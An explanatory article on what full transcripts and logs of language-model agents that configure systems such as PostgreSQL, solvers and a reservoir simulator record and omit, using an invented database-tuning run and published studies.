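# Full transcripts of language-model agents that configure systems: what they record, what they show and what they leave out

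## Agents that configure systems, and why their conversations are kept

Most large programs have settings, which are named values that change how the program behaves without changing its code. A database has settings for how much memory it may use, and an operating-system kernel has settings for how it divides processor time. Each setting has a default value that applies when nobody supplies another. Choosing values for a particular machine and workload is called configuration, or tuning when the aim is speed. Specialists have long done this by hand or with search programs that try many combinations and keep the fastest.

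Researchers have begun to give this work to language-model agents. An agent is a language model that a program, called the scaffold, runs in a loop, letting the model call tools and returning the results to it. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a platform on which agents build models of a system from measured data, the scaffold is called the "harness". It passes the task to the agent, executes the agent's commands, enforces a budget and stores a complete record of the session.

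Researchers study that record afterwards. Its core is the transcript, the ordered series of every request that the scaffold sends to the model and every response that comes back in one run. A log is broader and also covers such things as file changes and software versions. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of such records. They explain that the records are kept because they hold intermediate decisions and tool use that the final output often lacks. They also warn that even a detailed log can fall short as evidence.

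### From a single call to a loop

In a model call, a program sends text to a language model and receives text back. The request usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the scaffold. All the text the model receives in one call is its context. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so the program has to include anything that should affect the next response in the context again.

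For *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) built LLMTuna, a tuner that uses a language model to find good settings for training runs of small language models. On every call, the tuner's model receives a system prompt naming the settings under study, a description of each with its permitted range, a summary of the training code, and every earlier trial with its full configuration and score. The prompt also includes advice that three of the settings account for most of the result. If the model kept adjusting those three, this advice would be a likely reason, and a reader could find it in the request but not in the list of final values.

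A model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls. A tool call is a response in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies values for its parameters; the scaffold reads the response and carries out the action. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each call to the model includes a set of tools, along with their parameter names, types and descriptions. One scaffold may offer a separate tool for every editing operation, while another offers a single tool that runs any command the model writes. A later reader can see the setting and its value in a call to a tool for changing settings, but may have trouble spotting the same change in a shell command that makes it by text substitution.

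Suppose the task is to speed up a database. The scaffold assembles the first request from the system prompt, the task and the tool descriptions. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command that prints how much memory the machine has. The scaffold runs the command, adds the call and its output to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. The next tool call is for a page of documentation, which the scaffold fetches and includes in a third, longer request. A few rounds later, the model proposes an edit to the configuration file. The scaffold applies it, runs a benchmark and returns the score, and the model either proposes another edit or indicates that the work is finished. The scaffold can also stop the run when it reaches a limit on calls, time or money.

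Nothing in this loop reaches the database except through the scaffold, which makes the scaffold the natural place to record what happened.

### What agents configure

An early tuner already had most of these parts. Kramer (2024), in *Large Language Models for Tuning Evolution Strategies*, used the model LLaMA3 to choose tau, a setting that governs how fast a simple optimisation algorithm changes its step size. A program ran the algorithm and wrote each value of tau and the resulting score to a file. It then gave the file to the model and asked it to summarise the results in one sentence and propose a value not yet tried. The model settled on 0.95, inside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 that it had identified as good. Each round involved only one setting and one sentence of analysis, so a person could read the whole exchange in minutes.

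The systems of 2025 and 2026 are much larger. *TuneAgent* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to choose among more than 18,000 Linux kernel options, many of which depend on or exclude one another. The training rewards the model for following a fixed layout, with separate markers around reasoning, tool calls and configuration changes, which makes the transcripts easy to sort. However, the layout reward checks only that the reasoning is in the right place, not that it led to the change.

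In *StorageXTuner*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided the work of configuring storage systems among four agents: one runs benchmarks, one condenses the measurements, one picks the next settings and one keeps lessons from earlier trials. A single decision can therefore depend on text that passed through several conversations. They also report that language models do better when asked to edit a configuration than when asked to write one from scratch.

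*Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built around such edits. It tunes optimisation solvers, programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. After each run, the scaffold condenses the solver's log into a short diagnosis, and the model proposes changes to a few settings of the best configuration so far. The scaffold checks that the values are legal, that the combination is new and that the solver will load it. If a proposal fails, the scaffold returns the error to the model and requests another proposal. The final settings file contains none of the failed proposals. On easy problems, the method's loss (essentially solving time relative to the default settings) was 43.9% lower than that of the best of three conventional search methods.

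In *A Case for Agentic Tuning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents written procedures for measuring a PostgreSQL database server and adjusting related settings together, instead of recommended values. Simulators and software environments also have named settings with defaults, such as a simulator's time step and grid size or a software environment's package versions and environment variables. An agent that can run commands can change those too.

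These systems leave very different amounts of the decision-making to the language model. In the solver method, the scaffold fixes the order of steps and the model proposes the next edit, while an agent with a command line decides what to look at. *Nominate-then-Adjudicate* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to shortlist solver configurations and a single language-model call to pick one, without a loop. The transcript is then one request and one response, and most of the narrowing happens before it begins.

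### An invented run

In an invented example, an operator asks an agent to prepare a database server with 16 GB of memory for a busy web application. The server runs PostgreSQL, an open-source database with more than 300 settings, and the agent changes two of them. It sets `shared_buffers`, the memory reserved for the server's shared data cache, to 4 GB and gives "25% of memory" as its reason. It raises `max_connections`, the number of clients that may connect at once, from 100 to 500 and gives no reason. It never mentions `work_mem`, the memory that one sorting or hashing operation may use before it starts writing temporary files to disk, and leaves that setting at its default of 4 MB.

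The figures are realistic. PostgreSQL's *Resource Consumption* gives 128 MB as the typical default for `shared_buffers` and 25% of memory as a reasonable starting value on a dedicated server with 1 GB or more, which is 4 GB on a 16 GB server. PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication* gives 100 as the typical default for `max_connections`. Both settings take effect only when the server starts.

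The 4 MB of `work_mem` looks harmless beside these, but it is an allowance per operation, and a complex query can run several operations at once. If every connected client runs one sort that uses its full allowance, the total is

connections × operations per client × `work_mem`,

which comes to 400 MB with 100 clients and 2,000 MB with 500. With three such operations per client it is 6,000 MB, on a machine that has already given 4 GB to the shared cache. A hashing operation may by default use twice the allowance. Most clients of a web application sit idle most of the time, so the server may never come near these totals. Still, the agent has multiplied by five the possible demand from a setting that it never mentioned.

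Lin and colleagues' PostgreSQL study found the opposite problem, too little memory per operation. They applied two common sets of tuning rules to servers with 8 GB of memory. Both sets raised `shared_buffers` to 2 GB, 25% of the memory, and left `work_mem` at 4 MB. On a standard benchmark of 22 analytical queries, 7 became more than 10% slower than under the default configuration. They attribute this to the larger cache, which left the operating system less memory for the temporary files needed by sorts too big for 4 MB. The default configuration also sets `work_mem` to 4 MB, so the slowdown came from combining that value with the larger `shared_buffers`. They also list `work_mem` and `max_connections` as a pair that the documentation treats separately. This is nearly right, since PostgreSQL's entry for `work_mem` doesn't name `max_connections`, though it does include a warning that many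 sessions may use the allowance at the same time.

When the invented run ends, the relevant lines of the server's configuration file are these:

```
max_connections = 500
shared_buffers = 4GB
#work_mem = 4MB
```

The hash mark turns the last line into a comment. According to the note at the top of the file, commented-out settings show the defaults, so the file sets two of the three values and leaves the third alone. The file does not establish the effective configuration, the complete set of values the server runs with, because other sources can override it. PostgreSQL's *Setting Parameters* lists several, including a second file and the command that starts the server. The defaults also depend on the version. The November 2026 release turned JIT off by default (PostgreSQL, 2026). JIT compiles parts of a query to machine code while the server runs it. A file that omits the JIT setting therefore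 has a different effect after an upgrade to that release.

The transcript also records how the agent chose and applied the setting. Early in the run, the agent printed the machine's memory and opened the documentation page on memory settings. It considered 8 GB for `shared_buffers` but rejected it because, according to the page, using more than 40% of memory is unlikely to help. It set the value to 4 GB in the file, told the server to reload the file, and found that the current value was still 128 MB. The setting takes effect only when the server starts, so the agent restarted the server and confirmed that the value was 4 GB. The file doesn't show that the agent rejected 8 GB or tried a reload that didn't apply the change. It also omits the words "25% of memory", so a reader of the file could only guess that 4 GB came from a rule rather than a measurement.

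In the transcript, `work_mem` appears on the documentation page that the agent opened, a few entries below `shared_buffers` and with the warning about many sessions. None of the model's responses mentions the setting or the warning, although both were in the context when the model chose 500 connections. The 4 MB is therefore a tacit default, a value that the system supplied and that the agent never visibly considered. The model may still have taken the warning into account and seen no reason to write about it.

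Somebody who opens the record of this run a year later, perhaps because the server has run out of memory, will want to know four things. The first is what was set. The agent wrote two lines of a file, but several hundred values were in force. The second is why the agent made its choices. It wrote a reason for only one of the two, and even that reason may not be what produced the 4 GB. The third is whether anyone can check the answers. To check a claim that the agent overlooked `work_mem`, a reader has to trace it back to the requests and responses behind it, and needs some assurance that none are missing. The fourth is whether the result can be obtained again. The same task, given to the same model tomorrow, might end with 300 connections.

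## What a full transcript contains and how it is recorded

No record contains everything that affected a run. A transcript can reasonably be called full if it contains everything sent between the scaffold and the company that hosts the model during the run, in order and unaltered. This includes failed requests, requests from any helper agents, and responses that the scaffold discarded. It also includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and settings, which an on-screen view of the conversation usually omits.

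People sometimes use "transcript" for other kinds of records. A trace lists timed operations, each with a start, an end and the larger operation it belongs to. A trace of the PostgreSQL run could show that the seventh model call took nine seconds, perhaps without including any of the text the model wrote. A provenance graph links pieces of data to the steps that used and produced them, so a reader can start from the 4 GB in the configuration file and work back to the command that measured the machine's memory.

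An agent's summary of its own work also differs, because the model writes it. "Tuned memory and connections for a 16 GB server" would be a true summary of the invented run, but it leaves out the rejected 8 GB, the reload that changed nothing and the untouched `work_mem`. The summary is one response in the transcript, and a reader needs the others to check it.

### Ten criteria for a logging system

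Wang and colleagues compared 16 logging systems for agents on ten yes-or-no criteria. Three concern where the system records, five what it keeps, and two how it captures the information.

| Criterion | Question in plain words | In the PostgreSQL run |
|---|---|---|
| Where: execution | Do the records tie the steps of one run together? | The edit and the restart carry the same run number |
| Where: invocation | Does each call to a model or tool have its own record? | One record for the edit that wrote 4 GB |
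| Where: communication | Does the system keep exchanges between agents or components? | A handover, if a second agent ran the benchmarks |
| What: execution context | Does it keep each agent's identity and changing state? | Which agent was working, and at what stage |
| What: input and result | Does it keep the content that went in and came out? | The documentation page and the model's response |
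| What: runtime metadata | Does it keep times, token counts or costs? | Nine seconds for the seventh call |
| What: reasoning | Does it keep plans or reasons that the agent set out? | "25% of memory" |
| What: permissions | Does it keep what the agent had permission to do? | Whether the agent could restart the server |
| How: integrated instrumentation | Does the recording code sit inside the agent's program? | The scaffold saves each request |
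| How: boundary interception | Does it capture traffic from outside, at a network, tool or system interface? | A relay copies the traffic to the provider |

Under these strict definitions, a timestamp and a success flag don't count as input and result, and prompts and responses don't count as reasoning unless they contain an explicit plan or rationale. A full transcript meets the invocation and input-and-result criteria almost by definition, but it can easily fail on permissions, which matter a good deal in configuration work. If the PostgreSQL agent had stopped after the reload that changed nothing, a reader would judge it differently depending on whether it had permission to restart the server.

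Wang and colleagues found that most of the 16 systems record individual model and tool calls well, but that coverage of reasoning, permissions and links between agents is much patchier. They attribute the difference to how easy each is to observe. A program can copy inputs and outputs as they pass, but someone has to expose reasoning and permissions deliberately. Later processing can't recover what wasn't recorded. Watson, one of the tools they reviewed, reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs, so readers of a processed log need to know that the agent never wrote that text.

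### One call, field by field

The record below shows the call in which the invented agent set `shared_buffers`. It is a log record because it includes the tool result, the file change and the times as well as the request and response.

```
run, call         pg-0317, call 7, attempt 1, parent agent: none
sent, received    09:14:22.108, 09:14:31.640
request           request-0007.json, 48,212 bytes, SHA-256 9f3c...
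  model           example-model
  effort          medium
  temperature     not sent
  output limit    8,000 tokens
  tools           run_command, read_page, edit_file
response          response-0007.json, 3,306 bytes, SHA-256 41be...
  model           example-model-2026-10-14
  reasoning       no text; encrypted block of 1,180 bytes
  text            "Setting shared_buffers to 25% of memory."
  tool call       edit_file, identifier call_07a
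  tokens          12,050 in, 410 out
tool result       call_07a: one line replaced
file change       postgresql.conf
                  - shared_buffers = 128MB
                  + shared_buffers = 4GB
```

The `request` line points to a file with the exact serialized request, the structured text that the scaffold sent over the network. The indented lines under it are copies for searching. Keeping the original matters because a program that parses the request and stores only the parts its author expected will lose the rest.

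The stored request includes the full tool definitions, and their wording can influence what an agent does. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites experiments in which agents chose a tool more often when its description was longer or more positive. If the description of `edit_file` recommended it for small changes, that might be why this agent edited two lines instead of writing a new file.

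Sampling settings control how the model picks each token, the short piece of text (about four characters of English) that it generates at a time. Researchers used to record temperature, which controls how random the pick is, but current models may have no temperature setting to record. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation page on reasoning in its Claude models, most recent models reject any temperature other than the default, and the newest version of the interface rejects any request that includes a temperature setting. The setting left to record is usually an effort level, which affects how long the model works. OpenAI's documentation describes a way to change the effort level partway through a conversation, after which the response still reports the original level. A log that copies the level from the response will be wrong from that point on, but the request contains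 the change.

A provider can serve a new model under an old name, so TRACE, the auditing framework that Hagar built, records both the model name in the request and the name the provider reports.

The tool result has its own line because scaffolds often shorten long outputs before passing them to the model, so the next request may contain only part of the result. The complete output belongs in the log, and request 8 contains the shortened version, which is all the model received. The file change also has its own line, because "one line replaced" is the tool's report of what it did, while a comparison of the file before and after is evidence of what changed. The identifier `call_07a` links the response, the result and the change, and any later finding about this edit will depend on that kind of link.

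### Recording inside the scaffold or at the boundary

Most logging systems run inside the agent's program. Meridian Labs' *Capturing Transcripts* describes a typical one. A programmer marks a function with `observe()`, which takes one line of code. The tool then patches the provider's client library (the code that sends requests) so that it also copies each model call to a database. The tool can label each call with the task, the agent and the score.

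The database's `events` field holds everything that happened during the run, but its `messages` field holds only the input and output of the final model call. If the scaffold resends the whole context each time, the final call contains most of the run, and the two fields look much alike. If the scaffold has shortened the context along the way, the early messages are missing from `messages`. When a programmer nests one observed block inside another, only the innermost block writes a transcript, so a researcher should check that calls made between the inner blocks aren't lost.

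Inside recording also misses anything that bypasses the patched code. For example, an agent with a command line can start a script that calls a model through another library. A client library may also retry a failed request on its own, so a recorder placed above the library could log one call when the library sent three requests.

A recorder at the boundary copies the traffic from outside. AgentSight, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed, attaches small probes to the encryption library and the Linux kernel. It can capture both the model traffic and system-level effects, such as a shell command that starts another program. It works without changes to the scaffold, which makes it useful for commercial agents whose code outsiders can't change. The probes capture a request along with its process and time, but not its place in the agent's task, so somebody still has to work out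 that it was, for example, the second attempt to choose `max_connections`.

Other systems record at a gateway, a relay between the agents and the services they use. A gateway added to You and colleagues' solver tuner would capture each proposal and, in the next request, the error that made the model try again, but not the scaffold's check that produced the error. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine inside and outside recording, though each method captures much of what the other misses.

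Some providers keep logs, but these make a poor archive. Google's *Logs and datasets* explains that only one of the two main interfaces to its Gemini models stores requests by default. Stored logs expire after at most 55 days unless the customer saves them to a dataset. Logging also excludes inputs that contain PDFs, so if somebody gave the PostgreSQL agent its manual as a PDF, the logs might omit the most important call.

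### TRACE

Hagar designed TRACE for experiments on how instructions, tools and stored notes about a user change an agent's behaviour. It runs on a fixed version of Pi, an open-source scaffold, so that every run uses the same code. Pi normally loads any instruction files and extensions it finds on the machine. TRACE turns this off so that the researcher's own setup can't affect the experiment, and it records whatever each session did load.

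Each run has its own process and a fresh temporary folder. Pi lets extensions run code at set points in the loop, including just before it sends a request it has assembled for a particular provider. TRACE's recorder uses such an extension, which the agent can't detect. It saves the system prompt, the complete context before every call, the serialized request, every tool definition and call, and every file change in the folder. For each stored note, it also records when the scaffold selected the note, how it turned the note into text, where it inserted the text and whether anything altered the text.

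Hagar's own experiment shows why the assembled context is worth keeping. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. In some runs, the scaffold inserted one sentence about the user in a message that a user interface would not display. When that sentence named a publisher the user liked, the share of answers that cited the publisher among their first three citations rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. Someone who kept only the visible question and answer could not explain the difference. The same could happen in configuration work, where a stored note such as "this team prefers conservative memory settings" might change a setting without appearing in the task.

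TRACE would need some extension to cover a database agent. It records changes to files in its temporary folder, but a PostgreSQL server usually keeps its configuration file elsewhere, and restarting the server isn't a file change.

### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) addresses scientific workflows, where an agent's decision feeds into simulations and instruments, and a mistake may turn up many steps later. It extends W3C PROV, a standard for describing where data came from, which has three basic classes: entities (data), activities (things that happen) and agents (whoever is responsible). PROV-AGENT adds classes for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses, and connects them to the workflow's other data and tasks.

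A programmer captures these by adding one line above each tool's code, which records its inputs and outputs, and by wrapping the object that calls the model, which records the prompt, the response, the model's name and settings such as temperature. The software then draws the links. For the PostgreSQL edit, the chain would run roughly like this:

```
memory reading + documentation page -> prompt 7 -> model call 7
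    -> response 7 -> edit_file -> postgresql.conf -> benchmark 1
```

Souza and colleagues' example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model explores possible control decisions, a program scores them, and an agent prompts a language model to pick one. Each choice influences the next, and a print can have thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer who finds a flaw can trace it back from the bad layer to the prompt behind it, and forward to every layer that the same decision affected. With a plain transcript, the engineer would have to find these links by reading. The evaluation was preliminary because the live link from the printer's sensors to the simulation was still under development.

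The links show that one thing fed into another. Prompt 7 contained the whole documentation page, so the graph connects the page to the edit, but it does not record which sentence on the page mattered, if any. The graph would also contain no chain ending in `work_mem = 4MB`, because no step produced that value.

### What it costs to store everything

Because the scaffold sends the whole context again on every call, exact requests repeat themselves a great deal. Suppose a run has 200 calls and each adds 1,500 tokens, counting the model's response and the tool's output. The first request has 1,500 tokens, the second 3,000, and the last 300,000. Together they come to

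1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,500 × 20,100 = 30,150,000 tokens.

Storing only the additions takes 200 × 1,500 = 300,000 tokens, about a hundredth of what the full requests take. For n calls, the full requests take (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as the additions, so the waste grows with the length of the run. At four bytes per token, the requests take about 120 megabytes and the additions 1.2. One run of that size is easy to store, but a thousand would take 120 gigabytes. Ordinary compression helps only partly, because the common gzip format finds repeated text only within the previous 32 kilobytes, and late in this run the repeats are more than a megabyte apart.

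Storing additions is safe only if somebody can rebuild the requests from them. The log must therefore contain the starting system prompt and tool definitions, every later change to them, and each addition in its exact form and position, including encrypted blocks that a reader can't interpret. It must also contain the model name and settings for each call, because they aren't part of the conversation. Deletions must be recorded too. If the scaffold cut a benchmark's output to its last 50 lines at call 90 and the log omits this, the rebuilt requests will be wrong from there on. The log must also include text that the scaffold inserts for one call and then removes, such as the current time or the remaining budget, which is easy to forget. It also needs the version of the code that assembles the requests, since a changed template or an extra blank line gives a different request.

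Hashing is an easy way to check whether a rebuilt request matches the original. The hash is usually SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a value of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different value. If the scaffold stores the hash of each request as it sends it, a researcher can later rebuild the request, hash it and compare the two values.

In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited how messages between language models lead them to correct or spoil their answers. They had kept hashes of the prompts, and when they recovered the templates and rendered the audited prompts again, the hashes matched. This is strong evidence that they had the right prompts, but it is not evidence about the rest of the code. They report that they had not archived the exact source for every run, so no single version of the code accounts for all the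 results.

### What a full transcript still leaves out

The largest gap is the model's reasoning. Recent models write at length before they answer, and the three big American providers do not return that text as the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. On request, the customer gets a summary written by a different model. Otherwise the response contains an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the scaffold passes back unchanged so that the model can continue from it. The empty field is the default on all the newest Claude models. Some reasoning comes back as a redacted block, with no readable text under any setting.

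OpenAI likewise withholds the raw text and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature on every reasoning step and a summary that may be empty.

A researcher therefore has to ask for summaries before the run, because afterwards only the provider can use the encrypted block. Nobody asked for them in the specimen above, so the only record of the agent's thinking about 4 GB is one sentence and a count of 410 output tokens. Judging by the count, the model probably wrote far more than the sentence and the edit. Telling the model to write out its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable alternative, since Anthropic warns that several current models may refuse. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can keep every token it generates, as Li and colleagues did. Even the raw reasoning may not explain a choice.

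Providers also change what the scaffold sends after the customer's last chance to record it. Anthropic's system writes the reasoning and effort settings into the prompt. If a provider adds instructions of its own, they won't be in the transcript either. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes remove earlier reasoning from a conversation. If a scaffold switches from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of a run, the new model can't read the old model's encrypted reasoning, and the provider drops it without an error. The saved request still contains that reasoning, so a reader could assume that the new model received it. OpenAI's responses give the reason for such a removal in a field called `input_transformations`, which is a good reason to keep the whole response instead of just its text.

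In a long run, the conversation has to be shortened as it approaches the model's context limit. If the scaffold asks a model to summarise the early part, the summary is readable, and the original text is still available in earlier requests if someone kept them. OpenAI can also shorten the conversation on its own servers, but it then returns an encrypted item that it says is not meant for people to interpret. From that call on, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the context still included the warning about `work_mem` and many sessions.

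Failed attempts tend to be missing from transcripts because programmers write scaffolds to recover from them. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses language models to draft safety analyses of engineered systems. When eight of one model's responses were cut off, the tool entered "not applicable" in their place and recorded that it had done so. Without that record, a reader would think the model had judged that a hazard didn't apply. A configuration agent could cause the same confusion if its scaffold used a default value whenever a response failed to parse and didn't record the substitution.

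Transcripts also commonly omit helper agents' conversations. StorageXTuner's four agents, for example, hold separate conversations. A recorder attached only to the agent that picks the settings would capture the condensed measurements but not the conversation in which another agent condensed them. Each conversation needs its own transcript, plus a note of which agent started it and what the agents passed to each other.

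A transcript records the state of the machine only if a tool reports it. The PostgreSQL agent printed the total memory but may never have checked how much of it other programs were using. If a backup job running during the benchmark affected the score, the transcript would contain the score but not its cause. Software versions, hardware and background load have to come from the wider log.

### Secrets, retention and hashes

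Agents that configure systems handle passwords, internal addresses and sometimes customers' data. An agent that prints a database server's environment variables may copy the administrator's password into the context. If this happens at call 10 of the 200-call run, the password is in the output of call 10 and in all 190 later requests, but a log of additions contains it only once unless the model repeats it.

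The cleanest fix is to keep the secret from reaching the model. If the scaffold replaces the password with a label such as `[PASSWORD-1]` before it sends the tool's output to the model, the transcript is safe to keep, and it is still exact because the model received the label. Using the same label each time lets a reader follow the value through the run.

Redacting a message is harder once the model has received it. If a scaffold edits an old message during the run, OpenAI's newest models lose the reasoning that follows it, which can change the agent's behaviour, and Anthropic may reject the request. Redaction after the run affects only the stored copy, but the rebuilt requests then no longer match their hashes, so the log should state what was removed, where and by what rule. Redaction programs cannot search encrypted reasoning blocks, which may contain a password if the model wrote it while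 thinking.

Deleting old text limits the damage from a leak. Google lets customers choose whether its own logs are kept for 7, 14, 28 or 55 days. With any of these limits, the text will be gone if a server runs out of memory a year later and someone opens the record to find out why. One compromise is to delete the text and keep the hashes.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool goes further and stores the text of prompts and responses only if the user asks for it. For each model call, it writes one line with the time, step, model, temperature, seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable), lengths, token counts, delay and any error. The line includes the prompt and response only as SHA-256 hashes. A separate file for the run records the software version, the full command line, and hashes of the system description and of the principles given to the model. Anyone who has a prompt can use its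 hash to confirm that the tool sent it, but nobody can read a prompt from its hash.

A hash-only log suits a tool whose prompts can be reconstructed from saved files, but it suits an agent much less well. If a single benchmark output is missing, nobody can rebuild the later requests that contained it, so there is nothing to check against their hashes. Running the model again won't fill the gap, because it may well produce different text. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that providers don't guarantee identical output even with a fixed seed and temperature. For the PostgreSQL run, a hash-only log would show that a seventh call took place and how long its response was, but it would not contain the words "25% of memory".

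Hashing a prompt does not always keep its contents secret. An outsider who knows everything in a prompt except a four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possible versions and see which one matches the recorded hash. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key, but then only people with the key can check a prompt against its hash.

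## Settings the agent chose and settings it inherited

The invented database run ended with two edited lines and more than 300 settings in force. To work out an effective configuration like this one, start from the defaults that this version of the software supplies on this machine, and overwrite them with every value that somebody has set explicitly. For each setting:

value in force = the explicit value if there is one, otherwise default(version, machine)

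An agent can set a value only by writing a tool call, so the transcript contains the values the agent set explicitly, though not necessarily those that others set. Defaults come from the software and appear in the transcript only if a tool prints them. The PostgreSQL agent printed one, the old 128 MB for `shared_buffers`. It also opened a documentation page that lists dozens more, but the page covers one version of PostgreSQL and the server may run another.

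Some defaults also depend on other settings. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the cache `transaction_buffers` defaults to 1/512 of `shared_buffers`, with a minimum of 16 blocks and a maximum of 1,024 (a block is typically 8 kB). The default is therefore 256 kB when `shared_buffers` is 128 MB, and reaches its maximum of 8 MB when `shared_buffers` is 4 GB. Two more caches follow the same rule, so the agent changed four values when it edited one line. The three caches take only about 23 MB of extra memory in all, but anyone who lists the changes from the tool calls will miss them.

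Even an explicit value can have a different effect in a new version. In the November 2026 release, PostgreSQL's developers raised the default of `max_locks_per_transaction` from 64 to 128 and warned in the release notes that a setting must now be twice as large to give the same capacity. Someone who upgraded and kept an explicit setting of 64 would get half the capacity they had before.

### Four ways to arrive at a value

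| Case | Example | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| Set | The agent changes `shared_buffers` to 4 GB | A tool call with the value |
| Considered and kept | The agent writes that 4 MB of `work_mem` is enough for short queries | A sentence, but no change |
| Never mentioned | The agent writes nothing about `work_mem` | Nothing from the model |
| Forced | The agent asks for one value and the system uses another | A tool call with a value that is not in force |

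Forced values are easy to misread. PostgreSQL's `vacuum_buffer_usage_limit` sets how much of the shared cache a clean-up job may use, and the server silently caps it at one eighth of `shared_buffers`. If the agent had set it to 1 GB with `shared_buffers` at 4 GB, the server would have used 512 MB. The transcript would show a successful edit, and a reader would credit the agent with a value that nobody picked. Other systems, such as the solver tuner of You and colleagues, reject an illegal value with an error, so the conflict is on record.

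In a transcript, a default that the agent considered and kept looks the same as one it overlooked, unless the model wrote something about it. A researcher might find evidence of the decision in an open model's reasoning, but the reasoning of the big commercial models is hidden, so if the visible text doesn't mention the default, the researcher can't tell which happened.

An agent's silence about a default is stronger evidence of an oversight if the agent usually mentions the defaults it considers and keeps. Suppose it mentions one in five of them. The probability of silence is then 0.8 if the agent considered `work_mem` and 1 if it did not, so silence multiplies the odds of an oversight by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. For an agent that mentions 19 out of 20, the factor would be 20. The invented agent gave no reason for raising `max_connections`, a setting it certainly chose, so its silence about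 a setting it left alone is weak evidence. "Tacit default" is a safe label because it means only that the agent never visibly considered the setting, which is a much weaker claim than "the agent forgot `work_mem`".

### Why an untouched setting still matters

An auditor has reason to check the defaults too, because changing one setting can make an untouched default a problem. `work_mem` stayed at 4 MB, but the extra connections raised its possible total from 400 MB to 2,000 MB, assuming one work area per connection. To hold the total at 400 MB, the agent would have had to cut `work_mem` to 0.8 MB.

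The `temp_buffers` limit also applies to each session. It allows up to 8 MB for temporary tables by default, or 800 MB for 100 sessions and 4,000 MB for 500. If the application uses temporary tables heavily, they can take more memory than the sorting that `work_mem` limits, and the agent never mentioned `temp_buffers` either. Sessions take this memory only as they need it, so these figures are maximums. Still, 4,000 MB for temporary tables, 2,000 MB for sorting and 4 GB for the shared cache make about 10 GB on a 16 GB machine, and the agent explicitly set only the shared cache size.

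### JutulGPT and its reference model

*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented real case, an agent called JutulGPT. JutulGPT sets up models for JutulDarcy, an open-source reservoir simulator, which calculates how fluids such as water and oil move through porous rock underground. The user describes a reservoir in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code that builds and runs the model.

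JutulGPT works in a loop of three steps. It first interprets the request and looks for choices the user left open. When it finds one, it either asks the user or picks a value and logs the assumption. It then searches the documentation and examples, writes code, and checks it with a linter, which finds mistakes without running the code. Finally, it runs the simulation, reads the errors and the solver's messages, and repeats the loop if something has failed. The scaffold also logs the prompts, tool calls, generated code and output. Lie and colleagues used GPT-5.2 at temperature zero and published the complete logs.

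The loop ends when the simulation runs to completion and no known ambiguity remains. JutulDarcy completes a run only if its solver converges and its mass-balance errors are below a tolerance, so completion rules out many mistakes. But it doesn't guarantee that the model is the one the user wanted, because simulations of two quite different reservoirs can both run to completion.

For the main test, the researchers asked for a model of an oil field in which injected water pushes the oil towards the wells. The grid had 100 × 100 × 30 cells and covered a block of rock 1,000 metres square and 50 metres thick. The block had three layers that differed in average permeability, which is how easily fluid passes through rock, and the agent had to bend all of it into a dome. Four wells in the corners would inject water and three in the interior would produce oil. Over ten years, the injected water had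 to add up to one pore volume, the volume of all the spaces in the rock. At the end of the request, the researchers told the agent to consult the user on important decisions and to state all its assumptions.

The agent did this fairly well. It asked about porosity (the share of the rock that is empty space), the fluids' viscosities and densities, the starting conditions, the wells and the size of the dome, and for each it proposed a value and gave a reason. The user overruled it once, replacing a constant porosity with a random one. The simulation finished after several failed runs and repairs, and the agent confirmed that exactly one pore volume had been injected.

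### The default that nobody logged

In all those questions, the agent never asked whether the fluids were compressible, meaning whether their density rises with pressure. Its code didn't specify this either, so the simulator treated them as compressible by default. Lie and colleagues point out that a log of the agent's assumptions can't include a choice the agent never made.

JutulDarcy's *Secondary variables (properties)* gives the formula for a fluid with constant compressibility:

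ρ = ρ_ref × exp((p − p_ref) × c)

Here ρ is the density at pressure p, ρ_ref is the density at a reference pressure p_ref, and c is the compressibility. If c = 0, the density does not change with pressure. The reference model's densities were 1,000 kg per cubic metre for water and 800 for oil, both at a surface pressure of about 1 bar. The pressure in the simulated reservoir was 88 to 90 bar. Suppose the oil's compressibility is 0.001 per bar. At 89 bar its density is 800 × exp(0.088), or about 874 kg per cubic metre. If the water's density barely changes, the difference between the two densities falls from 200 to about 126 kg per cubic metre.

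That difference drives the water downwards. In the compressible reference model the pull was weak, and water and oil formed a patchy mixture. In an otherwise similar model with constant densities, Lie and colleagues found that the water sank quickly and ran along the bottom layer, which was also the most permeable. An engineer would plan the wells differently for the two cases.

In an earlier and simpler test in the same study, JutulGPT wrote a compressibility for each fluid into its code and repaired the line when the simulator rejected it. The agent could therefore specify compressibility, but the logs contain nothing comparable for the larger model. It is unclear why the agent omitted the step there.

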